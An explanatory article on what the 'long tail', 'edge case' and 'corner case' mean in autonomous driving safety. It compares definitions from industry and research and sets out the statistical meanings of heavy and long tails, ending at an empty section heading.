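# The long-tail challenge in autonomous vehicle safety: what the phrase means and why it has no formal definition

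## What is the "long tail" of driving?

In self-driving car engineering, the "long tail" is the large number of unusual driving situations that each occur rarely, such as a mattress lying in the lane or a car coming the wrong way down a street. The "long-tail challenge" is the problem of making a vehicle safe in those situations as well as in ordinary traffic. Engineers, companies and reporters have used the phrase since at least the late 2010s to explain why a car that handles almost every mile well may still be unfit to drive unsupervised. It is still current, as in *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a post for the self-driving developer Mobileye about how to reach very low error rates in rare, safety-critical scenarios.

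### How an automated driving system learns from the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, and a vehicle equipped with one is an autonomous vehicle. Drago Anguelov led research at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. His MIT guest lecture *Drago Anguelov (Waymo)* (2019) divides the software's work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates what the people in the scene will do over the next second, or the next ten. Planning chooses how the vehicle should steer, brake and accelerate.

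Companies design an ADS to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), a set of conditions that covers roads, places, speeds, weather and hours. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, call restricting the ODD the straightforward way to avoid long-tail problems, since the operator does not use the self-driving function in cases that the designers never considered. They add that this works only for known dangers. An operator can keep its cars parked when it snows, but it cannot exclude a pedestrian who does something nobody foresaw.

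Much of the software consists of models that engineers train on examples, rather than rules they write by hand. Anguelov describes the process as a loop. Vehicles record sensor data as they drive. Engineers select parts of the recordings, and human labelers mark the objects in them, such as cyclists and parked vans. Training adjusts the model until its output comes close to the labels. The team tests the new model, loads it onto the vehicles and sends them out to record more. Some labels don't need a human. For a model that predicts what a cyclist will do, the correct answer can come from later in the recording, which shows what the cyclist did two seconds afterward.

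Most of the recordings show routine driving, such as lane-keeping, queueing and waiting at lights. Anguelov said that the models may already do well in these common scenarios, so each additional mile of data is less useful than the last. Waymo's engineers therefore search the recordings for rare examples, and for moments when the models were uncertain or inconsistent, and have those labeled.

How uneventful the record is depends on exposure, the amount of driving over which events are counted. Exposure can be measured in miles, hours, trips or encounters of some type, such as left turns across traffic. The event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the human rate at about one fatality per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven some ten million miles on public roads by the time of Anguelov's lecture. At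 the human rate, that much driving would produce a tenth of a fatal crash on average. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would most likely have recorded no fatal crashes, leaving its models none to learn from.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares the situation to studying a lottery by buying tickets. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he imagines a sample of a million Powerball tickets. The sample is unlikely to contain the grand prize or even a one-million-dollar prize, so an estimate of the payoffs based on it would leave out the outcomes people care about most. In his analogy, severe crashes take the place of the large prizes, as rare losses instead of rare wins.

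### The picture behind the phrase

Suppose an engineer cuts a year of a fleet's recordings into short episodes and groups together those she decides to count as the same kind of situation. She draws a bar for each kind, with its height showing the number of episodes, and arranges the bars from tallest to shortest, left to right. "Following a car in the same lane" and "waiting at a red light" are at the far left. The bars drop steeply, then flatten into a strip of very low ones, many representing a single episode. The strip would be longer if the fleet had driven longer. This chart shows a rank-frequency distribution, with the tall bars as its head and the low strip as its tail.

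Probably the best-known long-tail example comes from Chris Urmson, who directed Google's self-driving cars. He showed a conference a scene in which a woman in an electric wheelchair chased a duck back and forth across an intersection. Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets* reports that he said he would never have come up with that scenario, however long he had been given. Anguelov's lecture includes a cyclist carrying a stop sign, which the car must not obey, and a big pile of poles coming towards a stopped Waymo vehicle. It also shows a driver running a red light at high speed just as the Waymo car was about to set off on green. Publicity from Intel, at the time the parent company of Mobileye, gives the example of a low sun that resembles a traffic light.

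These cases are hard for different reasons. The stop sign is a familiar object in the wrong place, and software that only recognizes signs will misinterpret it. The red-light runner is fully visible but violates the assumption that drivers obey signals. The low sun makes the sensor reading ambiguous.

Whether a case belongs to the tail can depend on how narrowly people choose to define each kind of situation. Among his examples, Anguelov showed a lane that somebody had closed off with cones, and he remarked that construction happens a lot. "Construction zone" is a common kind of situation, but "construction zone with this particular arrangement of cones" may be one of thousands of rare ones.

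### From statistics to shops to streets

Statisticians studied frequency distributions with a long tail well before anyone applied the phrase to business, according to History of Information's *The Long Tail*. Chris Anderson popularized the phrase in October 2004 with a Wired article, also called *The Long Tail*, about online sales of music, films and books. A physical shop stocks only what sells well enough to pay for its shelf space. An online shop has no such limit, and Anderson reported that its customers buy a little of nearly everything. An average record store held about 40,000 tracks, but listeners to the streaming service Rhapsody played each of its top 400,000 at least once a month. By his figures, more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles, the number an average Barnes & Noble carried. Together, the titles that hardly anyone buys could make a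 bigger market than the hits.

When applied to driving, the phrase keeps the basic argument that a great many small items add up to a large total. Two features of Anderson's case are harder to apply to driving. A shop has a catalogue, so nobody disputes what counts as one title, but there is no catalogue of driving situations. Anderson could also treat all sales as equal, because a rare title earned the same margin as a hit. Encounters on the road have very unequal consequences, since one rare situation may delay a car by a few seconds and another may kill someone.

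The idea of a long tail was used in computer vision, the branch of computing that interprets images, after retail and before driving. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing Long-tail Distributions of Object Subcategories*, argued that any one type of object has a few common varieties and many rare ones. (This is the same Anguelov, then at Google.) *Mid-level Representation for Visual Recognition* (2015) explains that, as a result, a model trained on pictures of people learns the upright body well but fails on abnormal poses, which are individually rare but collectively make up a large part of the population. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, measured the effect by training a then state-of-the-art network on eBird, a large dataset for distinguishing fine-grained categories. Accuracy was excellent for well-represented categories but fell sharply as the number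 of training examples shrank, and what the network had learned from the common categories gave it almost no help with the rare ones. That last result concerns the methods of 2017, and later models may generalize better.

Concern about rare driving situations predates the phrase "long tail" in self-driving, and two early texts describe the problem without using the word "tail". "Every mile is a chance to discover something unusual," Lawrence Burns, a consultant to Google, said in the San Jose Mercury News article *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (2014). Google's self-driving project explained in *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) that even a million miles or more of testing could not be expected to show everything possible. The project had set up a team to invent "rare and diabolical situations" and stage them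 on a test track.

An early documented use of "tail" for driving dates from March 2017. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang and Ramanan (2017) observed that the standard image collections for training pedestrian detectors show people walking normally on sidewalks, while performance matters most in scenes such as children playing in the street. They called pictures of such scenes "in-the-tail" data and gathered 951 of them, largely by searching the web for terms like "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider". They used these terms to find dangerous scenes and did not measure how often such scenes occur. The collection includes people looking at their phones while crossing the street, which Huang and Ramanan describe as increasingly common. This early use of the term therefore already mixed rarity with danger.

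Koopman warned in a June 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that a "heavy tail distribution of surprises" could defeat any plan of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. Anguelov's lecture "Taming the Long Tail of Autonomous Driving Challenges" went online on 12 February 2019, according to Glasp's *Drago Anguelov (Waymo)* (2019). He said that getting a car to drive in the common cases is one type of effort and taming the rest is another.

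None of these is proven to be the first use, and there may well be earlier ones in talks and company documents. The phrase probably came into driving from computer vision, since Ramanan and Anguelov had both worked on the 2014 vision paper. But Koopman's "heavy tail" is closer to the statisticians' vocabulary, so the idea may have come from more than one field.

### The usual claim, and the complaint about it

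People who speak of the long tail of driving usually mean that rare situations, though each is improbable, together account for much of the risk. Koopman describes a huge number of rare events. Each is unlikely and so probably missing from the training data, but there are too many of them to ignore.

For example, if there were 10,000 kinds of situation that each occurred once every ten million miles, a vehicle would encounter one of them every thousand miles on average, even though it would almost never encounter any particular kind.

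Risk depends on harm as well as frequency. If *f* is the number of encounters per mile with a given kind of situation and *h* is the expected harm from each encounter, the total risk per mile is the sum of *f* × *h* over all kinds. The claim is that the kinds in the tail contribute a large share of that sum. There is reason to expect a high *h* in the tail, because a model with few training examples of a situation tends to handle it badly. In a talk posted on the site of the conference MLconf, the self-driving company Cruise said that the events a vehicle sees very infrequently are often the most dangerous. But in the duck example, Urmson's remedy was for the car to register that the scene is weird and wait until it is over. Where waiting is safe, *h* may be close to zero however strange the scene. The claim is plausible, but in this form it is unmeasured. Koopman offers no count of kinds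 or of crashes to settle the matter, and says that he is after intuition and not mathematical rigor.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University write that "long tail" is "frequently used in a handwaving manner without a formal definition", and that this lack of understanding impedes progress on the problem. Their 2022 preprint gave the usual meaning as the need to handle seemingly endless safety-critical scenarios of low probability. It attributed the name to the long-tailed shape of a curve that, quite unlike the engineer's bar chart, relates how often an event occurs to what it costs developers to handle it.

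Liu and Feng did not survey the literature to show how widespread the loose use of the phrase is, and some formulas do use "long-tail". For instance, Zhou and colleagues formally define a "long-tail rate", which measures how little confidence past data give that a particular driving policy will get through a particular case. Two cars with different training could have different rates for the same case, so the formula does not identify which situations are rare on the road. Liu and Feng consider the shape of the distribution inessential and propose the term "curse of rarity" instead.

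One can accept the complaint without accepting that remedy. If two teams counted the long-tail events in the same ten million miles of recordings, one might count every kind of situation that occurs fewer than five times, and the other every close call that was not in its models' training data. Both would be following ordinary usage, but their totals could differ by any factor. To compare them, the teams would have to agree on what counts as one kind of situation, how rare it must be and over how much driving, and whether to include harmless events, such as an encounter with a duck.

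## How is the phrase used in practice, and are "edge case" and "corner case" clearer?

Real users of the phrase differ at least as much as those two imaginary teams. They variously use "long tail" for situations that have few examples in a dataset, seldom occur on the road, lead a model to make large errors, have never been met before, or are dangerous. They also use it for the last stretch of performance that a system needs before it can drive unsupervised. A mattress falling off a truck on a freeway fits nearly all of these senses, which is probably why people slide from one to another, but many situations fit only one.

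### What company heads and researchers mean by it

On 8 January 2026 Elon Musk, who heads Tesla, wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly ten billion miles of training data, because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." Pplware's *Elon Musk afirma* reproduces the post. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), he wrote it during an argument about the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just announced that it was working on autonomous driving. Tesla's supporters replied that Nvidia would be far behind on real-world training. Musk's comment on Nvidia's program is easier to interpret. He said its engineers would find it "easy to get to 99% and then super hard to solve the long tail", according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*.

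Here the tail is the last percent of performance before deployment. Musk did not say what the percentage measures. A system that gets 99% of miles right goes wrong every hundred miles on average, but one that can handle 99% of all kinds of situation might drive for months without trouble if the remaining kinds are rare enough. Russell Ong, who leads product management at the data-labeling company iMerit, used a similar figure in a February 2026 Tech Brew article, saying that carmakers had learned that the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. Moving from 99.9% to 99.997% cuts the permitted failures from 100 to 3 in 100,000.

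Musk's estimate of ten billion miles has since been partly tested. By early January, Tesla's customers had driven about seven billion miles with Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-supervised system. When the total passed ten billion later in the year, Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD* reported that an unsupervised version still did not appear close. This doesn't refute Musk, because he said the miles were necessary, not that they would be enough, and miles driven with the software are not the same as miles used to train it. But a tail described only as "super long" is compatible with any number of miles, so the phrase did not independently support his estimate.

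Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same phrase. He told Tech Brew that the tail is so long that "you're always encountering new situations all the time", and he compared trying to collect every case to a game of Pokémon. For Olson, the tail consists of situations a system has never seen. He thinks a system should be able to reason about them, as a newly licensed 16-year-old can, and that such a system would need far less data. Musk and Olson may well agree on how many odd situations the road contains, but they disagree about how far a system can generalize from its training data. Someone who heard each of them say only "long tail" would miss that disagreement.

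Researchers use "long tail" in several senses. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting how other road users will move, sorts earlier work on that problem into three groups. Some researchers count maneuvers in a dataset, where steady lane-keeping is common and hard braking or abrupt lane changes are rare. Others define the tail as the examples on which a model's predictions were worst. A third group looks for high-risk interactions, however often they occur. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, is a clear example of the third sense, because its "long-tail" training collection draws partly on datasets that other researchers had built for anticipating accidents. Accidents are rare per mile, but many are of a familiar kind, such as a rear-end collision in a queue.

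Rao and colleagues point out that a situation can be rare but easy to predict, or common but very hazardous. A horse-drawn carriage moving steadily along an empty road might be an example of the first, and a left turn across fast traffic an example of the second. A team that chose situations for its dataset by rarity would include the carriage and leave out the turn, while a team that chose them by risk would do the reverse. Both could publish the result as long-tail data.

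### How research teams select "long-tail" data

Frequency on the road seems the easiest sense to check. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, and describes them as scenarios that occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. The figure is a share of miles. Automatic search rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, from logs covering 6,391,012 miles, and human reviewers then kept 30% of that material. If the 30% applies to miles, they kept about 2,070, which is 0.032% of the total, so "about 0.03%" would be more accurate than "less than 0.03%".

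Waymo's 0.03% figure resulted from the team's search rules and the reviewers' filtering, not from a threshold set in advance. The rules cover flooded roads, uniformed people directing traffic, large debris in the vehicle's path and cyclists losing control. They also cover merging on a freeway and complex interactions at stop signs, which are not rare in themselves. Xu and colleagues give a frequency for the whole mixture but not for any one kind of situation in it. They describe the reviewers' task only as removing scenarios that were not long-tail, which makes the definition circular at that step.

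A share of miles can be converted only roughly into a rate of events. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, a 20-second segment covers a sixth of a mile, so the 2,070 miles would contain about 12,400 segments, or one for about every 500 miles of driving. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet about twenty such situations annually. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which makes fatal crashes roughly 200,000 times rarer. The term "rare events" covers both, though a vehicle could have plenty of practice with the more common situations and still have none with fatal crashes.

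*UniUGP* misquotes the frequency of the Waymo scenarios as less than 0.003%, a tenth of the original figure. Nothing else in the paper depends on this number, so the error is harmless there and easy to overlook.

To compare their Waymo dataset with others, Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro give each scene a rarity score from 0 to 100. The model received front-camera images and a prompt that described four tiers of rarity in terms of complexity, risk and long-tail factors, but no counts of how often anything happens. A crowded, dangerous intersection could therefore score as "rare" even if the same scene occurred there every afternoon. The Waymo data scored well above the other datasets, which is decent evidence that its scenes are more demanding but weak evidence about how often they occur.

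Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, used a vision-language model to help select long-tail scenarios. They started with driving logs that engineers at the robotaxi company Motional had already filtered, and cut them into 30-second clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip's front-camera video from 1 (nominal driving) to 10 ("highly challenging or rare"), a scale that combines difficulty and rarity in one number. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail scenarios. That percentage doesn't measure how many valid scenarios the model may have missed among the clips that scored 4 or less.

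The same team added a rule that an unusual element had to change what the vehicle did, for instance by making it brake, yield or change lanes. A pedestrian carrying a disco ball, one of Olson's examples of the unexpected, would not qualify if the car simply drove past. The rule sensibly excludes curiosities that make no difference to driving, but read literally, it would also exclude a clip in which the vehicle should have braked and didn't.

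In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) chose a whole category, construction work zones, instead of scoring clips. They turned dashcam videos of work zones in 17 US cities into 4,244 scenes for driving simulators. They say cases can be rare because of their objects (debris, animals), layouts (temporary lane closures), behaviors (a vehicle on the wrong side of the road) or environmental conditions (snow, glare). They call work zones a representative long-tail setting because they can combine rare objects, layouts and behaviors. Yet they also say work zones are practical to study partly because they "occur frequently in routine driving".

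Work zones are common, and as with Anguelov's coned-off lane, only their particular arrangements are rare. Ghosh and colleagues tested in work zones planning software that had been trained on a million ordinary driving scenarios. The three planners that relied purely on learning scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100, while the best planner, which combined learning with hand-written safety rules, scored 57.5. So a trained system can perform poorly in a common type of situation when its training data include too few examples of it, and "rare" here describes how often work zones appear in the training data better than how often they appear on the road.

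Rao and colleagues respond to the confusion most directly. The literature, they write, lacks "a clear and consistent definition" of long-tail trajectories, and they propose to combine three measurements of each recorded movement:

- prediction error, or how far a basic model's forecast ended up from the true position;
- collision risk, which they calculate from time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed;
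- state complexity, which combines how sharply a road user's acceleration changes with how fast it turns.

Rao and colleagues analyze the top 5% of the data on each measurement. This is clearer than most earlier definitions because another team could repeat the calculation. But a percentage cutoff produces a tail in any dataset, even one recorded entirely in queued tunnel traffic. Anyone counting tail events this way must also decide how many of the three criteria an event has to meet. If one is enough, the tail contains between 5% and 15% of the data, depending on how far the three groups overlap. If an event must meet all three, the tail contains at most 5% and possibly nothing. Rao and colleagues also criticize earlier definitions for depending on a particular model, but their own prediction-error criterion does too. Their main result is an error up to 28.8% lower than that of competing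 methods on the hardest 1% of long-tail samples. A team that chose its samples by collision risk alone could not compare its results with that figure.

### Edge cases and corner cases

The older terms "edge case" and "corner case" have specific meanings in general engineering. An edge case is a problem that occurs at an extreme of an operating range, such as the highest temperature a device must tolerate. A corner case occurs where two or more extremes coincide. In self-driving, however, "edge case" has drifted towards "rare" or "unusual", as Koopman notes in his 2026 essay, and people are unsure whether the situation must also be extreme.

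*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found no unified definition of an edge case. It quotes an earlier definition by Koopman and co-authors, in which an edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific design attention if the vehicle is to handle it reasonably and safely. "Rare" generally refers to situations that will happen often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem, but that the design or requirements process has not captured. Koopman was also the principal author of UL 4600, a safety standard that requires developers to argue, with evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. The definition has a similar practical purpose, which is to identify what designers still need to work on.

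This definition of "edge case" sets both a lower and an upper limit on frequency but gives no number for either. If an event happens once every ten million miles, a car covering 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years, while a fleet covering 100 million miles a year would meet it about ten times a year. The same event could be negligible for a pilot project and an edge case for a large operator. Rahmani and colleagues accept this and say that any threshold depends on the system, its ODD, the regulations and the company's safety objectives.

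The survey adopts a later version of the definition, by Vater and colleagues, which adds novelty as a criterion and separates the two terms. Under the novelty criterion, electric scooters could count as an edge case when they first appeared, even if they soon became common. In this version, an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally low visibility. A corner case combines conditions that are individually normal, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. This reverses part of the older engineering usage, in which a corner case combines several extremes. Thick fog at top speed is a corner case in the older sense but not in the newer one.

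Rahmani and colleagues report the distinction between edge cases and corner cases but barely apply it in their survey. They give high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn as an example of an edge case, and they review work on both kinds together because the literature uses the terms interchangeably. The definition of an edge case they adopt also omits the older clause about what the design process has not captured. Under the older wording, a situation could stop being an edge case once engineers designed for it, whereas without the clause a mattress on the freeway remains an edge case even after the car has learned to avoid it.

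*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. Frequency is not part of the definition. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera's view may be unpredictable, but it does not qualify because it is irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian behaving erratically 200 meters from the vehicle's path does not qualify either, because the location is not relevant. Bolte and colleagues argue that a strange event poses no major problem if the system can predict it, because the system can then take suitable action.

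Their proposed detector would compare each video frame with a forecast made from the preceding frames, then check whether the forecast failed at a relevant object close to the car's path. It would treat only mobile objects (people, riders and vehicles) as relevant, so it could miss a mattress that meets the definition.

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) describes corner cases as critical, rare and unusual, but its experiment recorded one whenever a person intervened. Two people controlled one simulated car. The first saw only a neural network's interpretation of the scene, in which each pixel belonged to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. The second saw the original scene and took over when the first seemed about to do something dangerous. Each takeover saved the previous three seconds as a corner case. The labels that the operators could attach to a takeover included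 "intervening out of boredom". The team had stopped the network's training early so that it would make more mistakes, and a corner case turned up every 3.34 kilometers on average. A better network would have produced fewer on the same streets.

The most formal proposal comes from Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Let *x* be a new sensor reading, such as a camera image, and *y* its correct label. Let *P* be the probability distribution of the labeled examples in the training set. The new reading is a corner case if and only if

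*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.

A corner case is a combination of image and label that has almost no probability under the system's training data. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two types. A semantic corner case contains something new, such as an unfamiliar animal, in an otherwise familiar scene. A co-variate corner case changes the whole image, as fog does, but the objects in it belong to known classes. Once engineers add relevant examples of a situation to the training set, it is no longer a corner case.

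Lists of difficult scenes reflect what people find difficult, and a system trained on different data may have different weaknesses. For example, an older classification lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have systems that drive autonomously only in traffic jams.

Applying the formula requires choices that it does not specify. Taken literally, the distribution of the training examples gives every new image a probability of zero, even an image of an empty road, because the training set is finite and no new photograph is identical to one already in it. One therefore has to estimate how densely the training examples lie around the new image, and then pick a threshold below which the density counts as "approximately zero". The detector by Schmidt and colleagues, for example, measures the distance to the nearest training examples. A different distance measure or threshold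 would give a different set of corner cases.

Koopman reaches a similar idea without the mathematics. His 2026 essay defines edge cases as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it, whether or not people consider them rare. They may be rare objects, rare events, rare combinations of common things, or common things that happened to be absent where the vehicle trained, such as heavy parkas in summer. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, even though yellow raincoats were not rare on the street. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

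Koopman's version is broader than the formula because it includes what the vehicle ought to do. He compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, then go. For the worker, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so the difficulty lies in the combination. Vater and colleagues would call this a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues might not, because they judge single images and leave behavior over time to future work.

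### Five situations under four definitions

The table applies the definitions of Rahmani and colleagues, Bolte and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues, and Koopman, in that order, to five situations. The verdicts are inferences from each definition's wording, and other readers might judge some differently.

| Situation | Novel or rare, and needs design attention | Relevant object in a relevant place that the system cannot predict | Near-zero probability under the training data | Under-represented in the training data |
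|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | No: common on school days | No while the bus stands still; yes if a child darts out | No, if the training images include stopped buses | Depends on the data, but a mistake counts as proof |
| Mattress on a freeway | Yes | Yes as worded; no in the 2019 detector, which covers only mobile objects | Yes, unless the training set has similar debris | Yes, unless the training set has enough such debris |
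| Officer overriding a green light | Yes; a corner case under the stricter distinction | Only if the officer's movements are unpredictable | Probably not: officer and signal are both familiar | Yes, if the combination is under-represented |
| Flooded road | Yes | Doubtful: water is hardly an "object" | Yes, unless the training set includes floods | Yes, unless the training set has enough floods |
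| Snow in a desert city | Yes, if the fleet is large enough to meet it | No: snow is a condition, not an object | No, if the training set has similar snow scenes from elsewhere | Perhaps not the snow, but perhaps snow together with local roads and drivers |

The definitions come closest to agreeing on the mattress and disagree most about the school bus. The disagreement also appears in ordinary usage. Tech Brew reported that many robotaxi mishaps do not count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common, and gave as its example the trouble Waymo's vehicles have had around school buses. Under Koopman's definition, that trouble is an edge case however common school buses are.

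The definitions also disagree about snow in the desert, for another reason. Suppose two companies' cars drive through the same snowstorm in Phoenix, and only one company has training data from Minneapolis. The storm is an edge case for both under the rarity definition, but it may be an edge case for only one under either definition that refers to training data. Neither answer is wrong, because how rare the storm is on that road doesn't depend on what a particular system's training data covers. A regulator who wants to know how often such storms occur needs the rarity definition, while an engineer deciding what data to collect needs one that refers to training data.

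Outsiders also cannot fill in the last two columns with any confidence. Judging whether a flooded road was an edge case for a given vehicle requires examining the company's training data, which reporters, crash victims and most regulators do not have.

### Is every mistake an edge case?

Koopman writes that, unless equipment was defective, a vehicle that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case", because it met something on which it was under-trained. By this definition, an outsider would need only to observe the mistake to identify an edge case.

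Whether the inference works depends on what "under-represented" means. Suppose first that it means something measurable without watching the vehicle fail, such as fewer than a thousand training examples of that kind of situation. If a car drives past a stopped school bus, and its training set contains 50,000 clips of stopped school buses, then the bus was not an edge case and the inference is false. The mistake must have another cause, such as mislabeled clips, a bug in the planning software, or training that rewarded progress too heavily compared with caution. None of these is an equipment defect in the ordinary sense, and more examples might not fix any of them.

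If "under-represented" instead means "without enough training to get it right", the inference becomes true, but only because it restates the mistake. The bus is called an edge case because the car failed, and that label is then used to explain the failure. This definition can't help anyone identify the bus as a problem before the failure, or find out afterwards whether more data would help.

In a footnote, Koopman writes that some may disagree with the statement, and that in his opinion their objections are about whether the training can be improved. He cites a March 2026 WIRED article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that systems that learn the whole task of driving, from sensor readings to steering, as one model may be hard to correct once they have learned a bad behavior. If he is right, a shortage of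 examples was only part of the problem, and "under-trained" is at best a loose description of it.

The definition is sound without the inference. A company could count its training examples for each kind of situation, state in advance how many it considers adequate, and then check whether mistakes are concentrated in the kinds with too few. That would make Koopman's "by definition" claim testable. The inference also has some use as a rule for engineers, because a team that treats each mistake as a sign of a gap in training will at least look for one.

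But identifying an edge case only after a mistake is too late for the vehicle. Koopman thinks companies will not collect enough edge cases to do without human help in the foreseeable future, and that they have in effect conceded this by employing remote assistants, people who advise a car from a distance when it is unsure. For this to be safe, he argues, the car must recognize that it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and rarely make mistakes. Recognizing the need for help is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not learned. A density estimate like that of Schmidt and colleagues has an advantage here because the vehicle can compute it while driving. But their proposal covers only perception, so it would not warn of a scene that looks familiar but requires unfamiliar behavior.

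### "Edge case" as an excuse

Koopman also criticizes the industry. He writes that companies too often use "edge case" in their public relations as a "deflection excuse for an embarrassing news story", on the assumption that rare events matter little for safety. He objects that a rare event can be severe, and that a near miss without injuries is still a safety problem because luck doesn't last as a fleet grows. He credits some engineering teams with taking edge cases seriously.

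Koopman names no company and quotes no press statement in the essay, so a reader cannot judge how common the practice is. No company replies in the comments beneath it either. The defenses he lists come from supporters commenting on videos of incidents, who say that the situation was rare, nobody was harmed, the cars are still learning, and they save lives overall. He accepts that some of these defenses may have merit.

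The Tech Brew article comes closest to an industry view. In it, Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, describes edge cases as odd or unique examples that a driver is unlikely to encounter but that the system must still manage safely. He adds that even relatively well-known situations can be complex to navigate, which explains a failure around a school bus by complexity rather than rarity.

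Koopman's definition makes "edge case" easier to use as an excuse in one respect. Under it, every mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case, so a company can correctly apply the term to all of them. If the term meant a rare situation, a company whose cars fail around school buses could not use it as an excuse, because school buses are common. Koopman would answer that the label excuses nothing, because an edge case in his sense is a gap in the training for which the company is responsible. That answer works only with readers who no longer use the older meaning, and most people who read "edge case" in a news story still take it to mean bad luck.

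## Are driving events long-tailed in the statistical sense?

Some quantities in driving may be long-tailed, but the statistical definitions don't directly cover the kinds of situation people usually mean by "the long tail". Statisticians define tails for a random variable, a number that varies by chance, such as the cost of a crash. The tail of a random variable *X* is the probability P(*X* > *x*) for large values of *x*, and the definitions describe how fast that probability shrinks as *x* grows.

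### Heavy, long and power-law tails

A variable is heavy-tailed if

E[exp(*sX*)] = ∞ for every *s* > 0.

The exponential gives large outcomes enormous weight, and the definition requires the weighted average to be infinite however small *s* is. *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, a set of Caltech lecture slides by Wierman, puts the condition on the tail itself, requiring exp(*sx*) × P(*X* > *x*) to grow without limit for every *s* > 0. This means that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential law.

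A variable is long-tailed if, for every *t* > 0,

P(*X* > *x* + *t* | *X* > *x*) → 1 as *x* grows.

If crash costs were long-tailed, a crash that cost more than some huge sum would almost certainly exceed that sum by more than $10,000. Every long-tailed variable is also heavy-tailed, and the heavy-tailed variables that aren't long-tailed are mostly mathematical curiosities.

A power law, or Pareto distribution, is one example of both:

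P(*X* > *x*) = (*x*ₘᵢₙ / *x*)^α for *x* ≥ *x*ₘᵢₙ.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when α is below 2, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. But many heavy-tailed distributions are not power laws, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve. Showing that a quantity has a heavy tail therefore does not establish that it follows a power law.

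Two imaginary fleets have the same average crash cost, $10,000. Costs follow an exponential distribution in the first fleet and a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $5,000 and α = 2 in the second.

| Probability that a crash costs more than | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 37% | 25% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| $200,000 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| $1 million | 1 in 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 1 in 40,000 |

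Crash costs in the two fleets follow similar distributions near the average but very different ones far above it. In the exponential fleet, a crash that costs more than $100,000 has a 37% chance of costing more than $110,000, and the chance of another $10,000 is the same from any starting point. In the Pareto fleet, that chance is 25% from $10,000, 83% from $100,000 and 98% from $1 million, and it approaches 1 as the starting point rises, as the definition requires.

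Wierman illustrates the difference with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to an unusually large total, many of them are probably a little tall, but if their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity. Similarly, if an insurer's crash costs had a tail like the Pareto fleet's, an unusually expensive year would probably be due to one extremely expensive crash rather than many slightly expensive ones.

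### What has a tail and what has only a rate

These definitions apply only to quantities with a size, such as the cost of a crash or the speed at impact. Speed has a physical maximum, and a variable with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense because the probability of exceeding that maximum is zero. It may still resemble a heavy-tailed variable over the observed range, which is often all that an engineer claims.

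Whether a crash occurs is a binary variable, coded as 1 or 0, so it has a rate, such as one fatal crash per 100 million miles, but no meaningful tail. The distance between fatal crashes can take many values. If the crash rate were constant, that distance would follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 million miles, which is the standard example of a light tail. An event can therefore be extremely rare without either variable being heavy-tailed.

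### Does driver behavior follow a power law?

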